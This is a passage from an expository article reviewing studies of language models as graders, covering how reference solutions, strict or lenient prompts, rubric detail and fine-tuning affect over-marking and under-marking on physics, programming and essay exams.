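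An explanation persuades a grader more when it appears to support the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images, varying only the explanation that accompanied each answer. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgments about as much as text written to persuade. The paper's controls suggest that it matters whether an explanation supports the particular answer.

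These two studies used different tasks and systems, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that an answer's length and polish affect its grade less than whether it appears to give a reason. The leniency toward "rubric-shaped explanations" at Irvine is consistent with this.

### Graders that cannot solve the problem

A grader that can't solve a problem may not know which step is missing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether a model can assess the reasoning if it can't tell whether the final answer is correct. Mahdavi and colleagues add that even a grader that can solve the problem another way has to know whether the student's own approach can be completed, and how much of it is left, to give fair partial credit.

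The grader's ability matters. Without a reference answer, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy in the Humanity's Last Exam study, at 0.84 and 0.80. Several weaker models were close to 0.5, the level expected from random guessing.

But weak graders can also be too harsh. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported an error in 95% of solutions and Qwen-2.5-72B in only 30%, although their balanced accuracies were nearly the same (0.53 and 0.54). Weak grading ability therefore predicts more mistakes, but something else has to explain why Qwen marks too generously and DeepSeek too harshly.

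A model can also solve a problem and still grade solutions to it badly. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on linear equations, which are among the easiest problems in algebra. Models that checked standard solutions well often failed on valid solutions that took an unusual route, especially when they had to locate the first invalid step.

The answer swap provides the best evidence that a grader will sometimes accept a flawed solution because its answer matches the reference, even when the grader can find the error. In 177 cases, a model correctly identified the first false step when it had no reference answer. When the prompt then presented the solution's wrong answer as correct, the model accepted the solution in 98 of those cases (55%). With the true answer in the prompt, it accepted the solution in only 2.

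The strongest models were also misled. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an error in 84% of the solutions used for the swap when it had no reference answer, but in only 27% when the reference was the matching wrong answer. For Fable 5, the rate fell from 83% to 19%.

### The reference-solution puzzle

Taking away the reference solution often increases over-marking, which is the opposite of what we would expect if graders were matching work against the supplied answer. In ProofBench, for instance, scores rose when graders had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

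A reference solution can reduce over-marking without stopping a grader from giving full marks for the expected expression. Of the 40 incomplete papers among the 100, ten contain that expression and 30 end in something else. Suppose that a grader without a reference solution gives full marks to the first ten, and also to ten of the other 30 because their results look plausible. With a reference solution, the grader catches those ten wrong results, which cuts the number of undeserved full marks from 20 to 10. The incomplete papers that contain the expected expression still get full marks. The grader may also start to reject the 3 complete papers in which the result is written differently.

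Yeadon and colleagues found a similar split when they gave the models the true answer. The models' detection rate rose by 30 percentage points for flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For the 24 flawed solutions that ended in the right answer, it changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3), which shows no sign of improvement but isn't firm evidence of harm.

In another version, the models gave a verdict before they saw the correct answer. After seeing it, some withdrew objections to sound solutions, as they should, but they also withdrew some correct objections to flawed solutions that had the right answer. Seeing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41 percentage points for sound solutions and 19 for flawed ones, compared with merely asking the models to reconsider. This version is closer to ordinary grading than the false-answer experiment because the supplied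 answer was true.

Most of the errors in those 24 solutions would lose a student few marks. Eight were in exploratory work or were repaired later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One of those two problems was about a violin with a mute on its bridge, and part of the task was to determine whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The solution had the correct answer, "down", but gave the decrease in amplitude as the reason, when the real reason is that the mute adds mass. Two cases are far too few to measure how graders treat failed arguments, the kind of error that matters most for over-optimism.

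### When a reference makes the grader too strict

The earlier warnings about reference solutions are mostly about answers being marked too low. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, had GPT-4 grade about 14,000 short science answers with and without a reference answer. It is one of the two studies that led Chen and Wan to leave the reference out of their prompt. The percentages below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

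| Dataset | Reference answer | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Share of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank (primary school science) | Supplied | 21.2% | 29.5% |
| SciEntsBank | Withheld | 30.3% | 23.2% |
| Beetle (basic electricity) | Supplied | 34.3% | 42.8% |
| Beetle | Withheld | 41.9% | 26.1% |

Without the reference answer, GPT-4 accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer correct ones. Withholding it raised F1, a score that combines both kinds of error, on Beetle and lowered it slightly on SciEntsBank. *SciEx* (2024), which used university computer science exams, found that adding reference answers generally improved LLM grading. These results are compatible because the best choice depends on which error is more common and which does more harm.

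Kortemeyer also told GPT-4 to accept an answer only if it was a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference, whereas an answer graded without a reference had to be correct and comprehensive. The demand for a paraphrase may account for some of the extra rejections.

The physics marking study by Yeadon and colleagues has a similar complication, because the prompt with the reference solution also contained an instruction to be strict about what earns credit. That instruction may partly explain why undeserved full marks became rarer and undeserved zeros more common.

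One of the two remaining cases of undeserved full marks in that study looks like over-optimism. The question asks for the force on a cork in a jug of wine, and the reference answer is 5,760 newtons. The response gives a force on the whole base of the jug instead, about 5,882 newtons. The researchers say the models accepted a flawed derivation despite a mismatched number. But the two values differ by only 2%, so the models may have taken 5,882 for the right answer with a rounding difference and overlooked the physics.

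The same study tried deliberately false reference solutions, for example with a sign flipped or a value multiplied by ten. The average error of the five models' combined score was 8% of the available marks with the true solution, 13% without a solution, and 32% with a false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to answers that the human markers had considered fully correct.

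One way to keep a grader from being too strict is to keep the reference solution and tell the grader how to use it. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) prints a prompt that states twice that the student's solution does not have to match the sample. This should keep the grader from penalizing unusual methods, but the prompt doesn't ask the grader to check whether work that matches the sample is complete.

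A reference that gives only the final answer can only expose a wrong conclusion. A worked solution also shows the intermediate steps, which a careful grader can use to detect that the student never cancelled, though a careless one can use them to fill in the missing cancellation. The answer swap tested only the final answer. A similar experiment could remove or alter one step of a worked solution and check whether the grader still detects when the student skips it.

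### What the written reasons can show

The evidence for matching comes from controlled experiments, while the evidence for gap-filling and keyword spotting depends more on people reading graders' output and inferring what caused the score. This is risky because the reasons a grader writes may not be what caused the score.

In the reversed swap, the researchers supplied a wrong answer alongside sound solutions. In 199 cases, the models flagged an error in a solution they had accepted when given the true answer. In 165 of these (83%), they placed the error in a step before the conclusion. The steps had not changed and, as far as the researchers could tell, contained no error. Someone who read only the explanation would conclude that the model had found a mistake in the physics, even though the wrong answer had prompted the objection.

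Experiments outside education also suggest that LLM judges credit features other than the argument. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured responses labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950, which the paper's subtitle calls an "unacknowledged shortcut bias". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studies what it calls rationalization bias, and cites earlier work in which LLMs preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising their style.

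A detailed record of the points doesn't show how the model interpreted the student's work. *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026) displays the credit for each part of a student's motion graph as a diagram. The paper notes that readers cannot uniquely reconstruct either the graph or the model's interpretation of it from this diagram. A model can misread a graph in several ways and still award the same points.

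The grader's written reasons are still useful for finding cases to investigate. An instructor who suspects over-optimism in the limit script could delete "= 5" from the margin and have the model grade both versions several times. If the model usually awards the points for cancelling only when "= 5" is present, it was giving credit for that expression, even if its reasons mentioned only the factoring.

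## Experiments with strict grading instructions

The simplest remedy for over-marking is to tell the grader to be strict. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tested 18 models on 1,051 Putnam competition problems and rewritten versions of them. An LLM grader marked each solution correct or incorrect, using a strict prompt for proofs and a lenient one for calculations.

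| | Strict prompt (proofs) | Lenient prompt (calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Computational error | Fails the solution, "no matter how small" | Allowed if the method is sound and the final answer is right |
| Gap in the reasoning | Any unjustified gap fails the solution | Fails only if the whole approach is flawed |
| Correct final answer | Required, but not enough | The most important criterion |
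| Reference solution | Supplied | Supplied |

If a student reaches the right value only because two sign errors cancel out, the solution fails under the strict prompt but can pass under the lenient one. The lenient prompt also has the grader look at the final answer first, which is risky if the grader is prone to over-optimism.

Strict grading has little downside in this study because solutions can't earn partial credit. The grading also seems reliable. Models from three companies graded the same 50 solutions and agreed on at least 49 of them, and a human audit of a tenth of the gradings found precision and recall above 97%. But Hao and colleagues did not grade the same solutions with both prompts, so these checks don't show what effect the strict wording had.

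### Two exams and 333 configurations

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (September 2026) tests strict wording on work that can earn partial credit. Ali Habibullah and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, used two programming exams on which two people had independently graded every student. The first, in computer vision, had 570 students and was worth 35 points. The second, in machine learning, had 1,038 students and was worth about 65 points. The team tried 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings on the first exam and 162 on the second.

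The reference score was the average of the two human totals. The two humans differed by an average of 2.61 points on the first exam and 5.13 on the second. The team considered a grader unusable if its mean absolute error was at least about three times the human disagreement, which meant 8 points on the first exam and 15.7 on the second. This limit is generous, since a grader could be wrong by 7 points out of 35 on average and still count as usable.

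The standard prompt contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution and a breakdown of the points for each task. It opened with a neutral sentence: "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The strict version replaced this with three sentences:

1. The first called the model "a HARSH teaching assistant".
2. The second told it to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, had bugs or departed from the rubric.
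3. The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

The graders never ran any code or saw the output of the students' programs, so they had to judge from the code alone whether a task would run.

### The first exam

The strict sentences put 14 of the 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) out of the usable range. The table shows some of these models and three closed ones. The number in an open model's name is usually its size in billions of parameters.

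| Model | Neutral MAE | Strict MAE | Result under the strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | Zero for every student |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | Zero for almost every student |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.31 | 25.48 | Average score of 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3.51 | 24.52 | Zero for 88% of students |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 9.66 | Out of the usable range |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 | Usable |
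| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | Usable |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | Usable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | Usable |

The average human score was about 26, so a grader that gave everyone zero would have an MAE of about 26. The team says the first three models in the table stopped grading.

Larger models did not reliably have lower errors. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an error of 21.02. The two largest models stayed in the usable range, but both belong to the Qwen family, so their size may not be the reason.

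The closed models kept grading but gave lower scores. GPT-5.5's signed error went from −1.65 to −4.25, and Claude Opus 5's from −3.24 to −5.02. Both had already under-marked with the neutral prompt, as had 13 of the 17 open models. None of the other four over-marked by more than 1.68 points, so there was little over-marking for a strict instruction to correct. A strict instruction would be similarly unsuitable for ProofGrader, which under-marked slightly more often than it over-marked.

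### Policy and tone

To find out which sentences made the grading worse, the team kept the "HARSH" sentence and added the other two separately and together. The table gives the MAE for the three models in this test.

| Model | Neutral prompt | "HARSH" only | With minimum score | With no partial credit | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
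| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

Calling the model harsh in the prompt raised the error by less than two points. Forbidding partial credit was enough to make Mistral and Llama stop grading, but the minimum-score rule harmed Qwen's grading more than the partial-credit ban did. The order of these effects was the same on the second exam.

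The team also changed only the adjective, keeping both policy sentences. Mistral's error was still 25.05 when the prompt described a "FAIR" teaching assistant with the harsh policy. Two other prompts, "rigorous" and "exacting", called for precise use of the rubric and left out both policy sentences. With each, only 2 of 13 models fell outside the usable range.

Tone still made some difference with the policy in place. GLM-4-32B's error was 9.66 with "HARSH" but between 6.41 and 7.43 with the three other adjectives, which kept it in the usable range. An instructor who wants careful grading would do better to ask the model to apply the rubric precisely, or to state what evidence earns a point (as the Brussels prompt does), than to forbid partial credit.

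### Three failure patterns

Models with similar average errors could fail in quite different ways. The team looked at students to whom a model gave zero on the first question and checked whether they received any points on the second. Applied to the 17 open models and two Gemini models, this check revealed three patterns:

- **Blanket zeroing (five models).** Most students who got zero on the first question also got zero on the second. The three models that stopped grading are in this group.
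- **Selective zeroing (five models).** The model gave many zeros on the first question but kept grading the second. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on the first question, and 284 of them still earned points on the second.
- **Uniform severity (nine models).** The model gave few or no extra zeros but marked most work down. Gemma-3-27B gave nobody zero on the first question, yet its average error was 11.55.

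In the selective group, the score sometimes contradicted the written reasons. The team read the reasons two of these models gave for their zeros on the first question, and found partial credit listed in 20% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's zeros and 43% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's. In the most extreme case, both human graders had given the full 12 points. The model wrote that the student had "completed most tasks correctly" and listed 10 points of credit, but entered a score of 0.

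Software could catch these cases by comparing the sum of the listed points with the score. That check would not catch over-optimism, because an over-optimistic grader lists the unearned points too.

The contradictory zeros may have arisen because the models received conflicting instructions. The rubric offered partial credit and the strict prompt forbade it, so the score followed the prompt while the reasons followed the rubric. Removing the breakdown of points should then have reduced the conflict, but on the first exam it increased the error in all five models tested, with Llama-3.3-70B's rising from 13.52 to 19.94. On the second exam, the error rose clearly in two of the five and barely changed in the others. The breakdown may instead have helped by giving the model a list of points to add up. The team leaves the cause open, partly because the rubric stayed in the prompt throughout.

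Two attempts to fix the strict prompt with more prompting had little success. In the first, the model graded each rubric row in a separate call, which should make it less likely to reject a whole question. On the first 100 students, this lowered GLM-4-32B's error from 8.90 to 5.01, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's only from 21.24 to 20.00, and Llama-3.1-8B still gave everyone zero. In the second, the model graded each answer with both the strict and the neutral prompt, then reconciled the two grades in a third call. This brought the scores back to roughly what the neutral prompt gave alone, but took three times as many calls.

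### Why the same words helped on the second exam

On the second exam, the strict sentences made ten open models grade worse and seven grade better. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 models had over-marked this exam, by 1.5 to 14.9 points on average, so lower scores were often closer to the human ones.

| Model | Signed error, neutral | Signed error, strict | MAE, neutral | MAE, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
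| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +10.44 | −1.55 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.31 | −1.67 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +9.13 | +0.09 | 10.36 | 6.79 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.16 | −17.20 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.90 | −9.63 | 4.70 | 10.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.21 | −13.07 | 4.57 | 13.24 |

The strict sentences lowered the first three models' scores by about as much as those models had over-marked. Mistral had over-marked almost as much, but its scores fell by 25 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had been nearly unbiased, so almost all of the drop in its scores was error.

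The models that over-marked most tended to improve most under strict instructions. Across 16 models, the neutral signed error had a correlation of −0.73 with the change in MAE, or −0.50 if Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave everyone zero, is included. Part of this relationship is built in, because a model that over-marks heavily starts with a large error and has more room to improve.

Lenient wording had the opposite effect. Telling GPT-5.4 to be lenient cut its error on the first exam from 4.69 to 2.69, because it had been marking too low, but raised its error on the second exam from 4.30 to 8.30.

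### Shifting scores and detecting gaps

An instruction can make an LLM grader more accurate on average without helping it find any incomplete arguments. The next table uses invented scores out of 10. Script 3 is the constructed limit example, in which the student concludes, without cancelling, that the limit does not exist. The grader gives it 10 instead of 6 and gives every other script two points too many.

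| | Human | Grader | Grader minus 2 | Grader that notices the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Script 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Script 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Script 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Script 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| MAE | | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Correlation | | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Subtracting two points from every score cuts the MAE from 2.4 to 0.4, but script 3 still ties with the best script. The grader in the last column still scores every script too high, but it detects the gap and ranks the scripts correctly. Judged by MAE alone, it looks five times worse than the grader that missed the gap.

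Subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged, but it lowers the MAE most when that number equals the median of the original errors, which is 2 here. If the grader had scored every script correctly except the third, its MAE would have been 0.8, and subtracting two points would have raised it to 2.0. The same reduction can therefore help on one exam and hurt on another, as it did at KAUST.

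Psychologists describe this distinction with signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models' confidence in their answers. In grading, sensitivity is the ability to tell earned points from unearned ones, and the criterion is how readily the grader gives a point. A stricter criterion makes the grader withhold more points of both kinds, while greater sensitivity can let it withhold unearned points without also withholding earned ones.

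In the KAUST study, strict grading instructions lowered the scores given by Gemini Flash-Lite, the cheapest Google model tested, but didn't make it better at ranking the students. This suggests that the model applied a stricter criterion. On the second exam, the instructions moved its signed error from +5.98 to −7.83 points, while its rank correlation with the human scores stayed at 0.88. On the first exam, the rank correlation went from 0.84 to 0.83.

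MAE can also stay nearly the same when a strict prompt lowers scores substantially. Qwen3-235B's MAE on the second exam was 5.40 with the neutral prompt and 5.18 with the strict one, and the team describes the model as indifferent to the strict wording. But its signed error went from +3.73 to −3.39, so students' scores fell by about seven points on average, and the model went from grading too high overall to grading too low.

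Strict wording can also make a grader worse at distinguishing between students. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gave 88% of students zero on the first exam, and the correlation between its scores and the human scores was only 0.25. Applying the same correction to every score cannot recover the differences among the students who received zero.

Making the prompt more lenient has the same limits. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed compared a prompt that required explicit evidence and complete justification with a more liberal one, using a discrete mathematics exam taken by about 28 students. The liberal prompt lowered the average error of all six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on the exam total fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few students, the drop in correlation could be chance,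 but there is no sign that the model ranked them better.

When a grader ranks answers correctly but scores them too high or too low overall, an instructor can correct the scores more predictably with arithmetic than with a harsher prompt. Sunkavalli found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human essay scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Calibrating on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when one LLM judge replaces another, recommends such a correction only if the ranking stays the same. If the ranking has changed, someone has to score the items again.

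The KAUST study compares scores for whole exams and questions but does not count the points graders gave for missing or invalid work, so it does not show whether strict wording reduces over-optimism itself. Grading the same scripts with and without the strict sentences, as suggested for the Brussels prompt, would test this directly.

### Removing the reference solution

Removing the reference solution from the KAUST prompt also changed the scores, this time raising the average for all five models on both exams. The table shows three of the five.

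| Model and exam | MAE with reference | MAE without | Signed error with reference | Signed error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite, first | 3.34 | 4.13 | −1.78 | +3.30 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, second | 7.53 | 12.46 | +5.98 | +12.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first | 7.49 | 3.12 | −7.35 | −1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, second | 4.57 | 4.73 | −0.21 | +1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, first | 5.68 | 4.29 | −4.84 | +2.16 |
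| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, second | 6.88 | 7.51 | +3.77 | +5.57 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved the most, but only on the first exam. When given the reference solution, it often took points off for harmless differences, such as different variable names or a different order of neural network layers. The team concludes that the model followed the reference too closely. On the second exam it was already almost unbiased, so higher scores could not help.

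These results fit the earlier finding that a reference solution helps a grader catch wrong work but can also lead it to reject valid alternatives. They also show that testing on one exam is not enough to decide whether to include the reference. An instructor who tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the first exam would leave it out, while one who tested Flash-Lite would keep it.

### Training the grader on human scores

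The KAUST team had more success with fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They fine-tuned five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on about 3,900 human-scored answers from both exams, then tested the models on work from 322 students who were not in the training data.

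| | First exam | Second exam |
|---|---|---|
| Average MAE before training | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| After training on the other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| After training on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| Difference between the two humans | 2.83 | 5.19 |

Because a model looks more accurate against an average of two humans, the team also compared each model with the two humans individually. In nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, the trained model disagreed with the humans significantly less than the humans disagreed with each other, and in the tenth there was no clear difference. This doesn't show that the trained models graded more correctly, since the human scores were the only standard.

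Training also changed the spread of the scores and nearly eliminated large errors. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly every student on the first exam a similar score, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the human scores. After training on both exams, the five models' scores had standard deviations between 7.3 and 7.5. With the neutral prompt, the worst untrained model was wrong by more than 10 points on 43 of the 114 test students from the first exam, but each trained model made at most one such error.

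After training, the strict sentences also had almost no effect. None of the three harsh prompts raised a trained model's error by more than 0.32 points. Before training, the strict prompt had raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error from 4.06 to 23.81. This change protects students from a badly worded prompt, but it may also mean that an instructor can no longer change the grading standard by editing the prompt, even with good reason.

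Fine-tuning requires hundreds of graded scripts, which a new course doesn't have. Training on one exam helped with the other, but both came from the same university. An alternative that needs fewer graded answers is to put examples in the prompt. Adding two worked examples per question, graded by a Gemini model, cut Qwen3-Coder-30B's error from 4.50 to 3.34 on the first exam and from 11.12 to 5.84 on the second.

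### Choosing a prompt for one model and one course

The KAUST results give little reason to choose a grader by its record on another exam. With the neutral prompt, the 17 open models' errors on the two exams had a rank correlation of −0.07. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the largest error on the first exam and was statistically tied for the smallest on the second.

Essay scoring shows a similar dependence on the model and the institution. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 psychology essays from three UK universities. They varied three parts of the prompt:

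- The marking criteria could be absent, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- The prompt could contain nothing about how marks are usually distributed, a description of the distribution, or that description with a warning that LLMs tend to give marks too close to the average.
- The model could give a mark directly, assess separate aspects of the essay first, or weigh the evidence for and against a grade band before choosing a mark.

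This made 27 prompts for each model. The next table shows the root mean squared error, which is like MAE but weights large errors more heavily. The last column shows the error from giving every essay the average mark.

| University | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error | Average mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, distribution with warning, direct mark | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric, no distribution, direct mark | 10.94 | 6.95 |
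| B | GPT, full rubric, no distribution, weighing grade bands | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric, distribution, direct mark | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric, distribution with warning, direct mark | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric, no distribution, separate aspects | 10.19 | 7.02 |

At every university, the worst combination did worse than giving everyone the same mark. Gemini did best with the full rubric at university A and with no rubric at university C. The parts of the prompt that mattered also differed between models. The detail of the criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini's error across the 27 prompts. For GPT, the scoring method accounted for 35%. For Claude, the scoring method accounted for 32% and the information about the distribution for 24%.

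These percentages are uncertain because they rest on only 27 prompts per model. The gap between the best and worst combinations is also probably overestimated, because Corsi and colleagues used the same essays, about 50 per university, both to pick those combinations and to measure them. The gap reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt, since the best and worst combinations always involved different models. The team has set aside another 611 essays to test whether prompts chosen this way also work better on new essays.

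## Experiments with detailed rubrics and required evidence

The strict wording in the KAUST prompts instructed the grader to give fewer points but didn't specify which points to withhold. A more targeted remedy is to state what a student must show to earn each point and require the grader to find that evidence in the answer before awarding the point.

### Two rounds of grading at the Indian Physics Olympiad

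In the largest test of this approach, from India, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade 520 handwritten submissions totaling 10,364 scanned pages (*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*). Of the submissions, 350 came from a national theory exam in the Physics Olympiad and 40 from a university exam in quantum mechanics. The other 130 came from the camp that selects India's Olympiad team, where 26 candidates each sat two theory papers and three experimental ones.

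The official marks served as the reference. One examiner had graded each question, a second had checked the grading, and students could ask for a review or discuss their marks. The rubrics already covered partial credit, common errors, alternative methods and errors carried forward, so the study is about improving good rubrics rather than introducing them.

In the first round, GPT-5.5 worked from the questions, solutions, official rubrics and some general instructions. The researchers then looked at where its marks differed from the official ones and changed the instructions. In the second round it graded everything again, without seeing the official marks or its own earlier ones. Several things were new:

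- GPT-5.5 went through each submission page by page.
- It had to identify where the evidence for each mark appeared.
- It checked more strictly that each score was one the rubric allowed.
- It reported its confidence and flagged parts that a human should review.
- Three question parts, worth about 3.6% of the available marks, had more explicit rubrics.

The exams had 7,058 separately marked answers to question parts. GPT-5.5 matched the official mark exactly on 63% of them in the first round and 70% in the second. The share that differed by more than one point fell from 13% to 7%. Its average signed error across all parts fell from about +5.4% to +2.2% of the marks available for a part.

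As with the Irvine quizzes, the published signed and absolute errors are enough to separate over-marking from under-marking. Each number in the table is a percentage of the marks available for a part, and arrows point from first-round values to second-round values.

| Type of question | Signed error | Over-marking | Under-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning | +13.3 → +4.3 | 15.0 → 7.5 | 1.7 → 3.2 |
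| Numerical | +4.7 → +0.7 | 7.9 → 4.2 | 3.2 → 3.5 |
| Derivation | +4.8 → +2.3 | 8.1 → 5.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Diagrams | +3.8 → +2.5 | 7.2 → 5.1 | 3.4 → 2.6 |
| Experimental data and graphs | +3.3 → +4.4 | 6.3 → 5.5 | 3.0 → 1.1 |

Conceptual questions improved the most, and over-marking on them fell by half. But under-marking on these questions nearly doubled, so about a sixth of the fall in signed error came from GPT-5.5 withholding more of the credit the examiners had given. On experimental work, signed error rose even though the grading became more accurate, because under-marking fell more than over-marking.

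In the second round, GPT-5.5 gave zero to 80% of the parts that had an official mark of zero. It gave the other 20% some credit, usually about one mark. It was least accurate when the examiners had given partial credit, matching their mark exactly 25% of the time in the first round and 33% in the second.

The researchers listed recurring causes of the disagreements they reviewed. GPT-5.5 sometimes gave partial credit to worthless answers that contained plausible symbols, text, tables or parts of diagrams. It also gave too much credit to correct-looking final answers, even when the reasoning had serious errors. These errors are over-optimism, or very close to it. The researchers don't report the number of cases, and they used the list to help shape the second round, so it is unclear how many remained afterwards.

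Looking for evidence in the working can also keep a student from losing marks for a copying error. In one electrostatics answer, the student derived the right formula but introduced an error of a factor of two when copying it into the summary box. GPT-5.5 found the correct derivation and gave full marks, as the examiners had. A grader that compared only the final expression with the solution would have deducted marks.

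The remaining errors made little difference to the most important decision. In both rounds, the same five camp candidates had the highest GPT-5.5 totals and the highest official totals. Finer distinctions were less reliable. In the national exam, GPT-5.5's top ten included only three of the examiners' top ten in the first round and seven in the second.

### One rubric before and after

The clearest example of a revised rubric comes from the quantum mechanics exam. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer find a marked item in an unsorted list. The computer's state can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, with one axis (x₀) for the marked item and the other (x₀⊥) for all the rest. Each step of the algorithm, G, reflects the arrow twice. The operation O flips the part of the arrow along x₀, and the operation D then reflects the arrow again. Together they rotate it by 2θ towards the marked item.

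The question asked for this diagram and a mathematical description of G. One student drew something like a circuit instead and described O and D only in general terms.

| | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 1 point if it is correct and explains all symbols | 0.5 for labelling the axes x₀ and x₀⊥; 0.5 for showing the rotation by 2θ |
| Mathematics | 2 points for a detailed description of G | 0.5 for defining x₀⊥; 0.5 for what O does; 1 for what G = DO does |
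| Incomplete answers | The grader decides how many points to give | No separate rule |
| GPT-5.5's mark | 2 out of 3 | 0.5 out of 3 |
| Official mark | 0.5 out of 3 | 0.5 out of 3 |

With the original rubric, GPT-5.5 accepted the circuit as a supporting diagram and took off one point because the student had not fully explained the geometry. With the revised rubric, it rejected the circuit because it was not the required diagram, and gave half a point for the general description of O and D. Giving that half point still took some judgment, because none of the new rubric items mentions a general description.

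A vague rubric explains the inflated mark better than a misreading of the answer as complete, because GPT-5.5 had identified the missing geometry the first time. The Brussels key, which rewarded any factorisation, had a similar problem. Across all 40 students, the revised rubric raised exact agreement on this question from 15% to 45% and reduced the average gap from 1.1 marks to 0.4.

A thermodynamics question gives a closer example of over-optimism. Students had to draw a cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy, and the rubric gave half a point for the correct shape without saying how the lines should curve. GPT-5.5 often gave the half point to sketches with the wrong curvature, even though the solution it was given included the correct drawing. The researchers then specified which lines had to be vertical, how the others had to curve, and how the temperatures compared. After that,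 the model stopped giving the half point to the sketches they had identified as having the wrong curvature.

### What the second round leaves open

The researchers made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which one helped. Results on numerical questions improved even though none of the three revised rubrics was for a numerical question. The general instructions may have helped, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

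One of the three revised rubrics could account for a large part of the fall from +13.3 to +4.3 on conceptual questions. It was for an 8-point national exam question on thermodynamics that asked students to give reasons for each answer option. Judging by the published counts, this question supplied 350 of the 706 conceptual answers, one from each candidate.

The researchers also revised the rubrics after seeing the disagreements on the same papers, so the second round partly measures how well they fixed errors they already knew about. Before that round, they tried the new thermodynamics rubric on 72 answers with large disagreements, and the average gap fell from 38% to 17% of the marks. Some of that improvement might have happened with the old rubric, since answers chosen for their extreme errors tend to show smaller errors when regraded. Pathak and colleagues recommend repeating the test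 on papers not used in the revision.

The confidence reports were useful but missed many errors. GPT-5.5 graded 1,898 question parts from the selection camp and reported confidence, with no flag, on 1,724 of them. On 87 of those, its mark differed from the official one by more than one point. Based on the published percentages, these 87 make up more than half of all errors of that size at the camp.

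### Taking the rubric away

A rubric usually combines the expected answer with criteria for awarding points. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much each contributes. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, extracted the official answers and criteria from the published exam documents.

Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six versions answered all the questions and then graded all six sets of answers. They also graded a blank sheet, which received zero every time, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of the marks.

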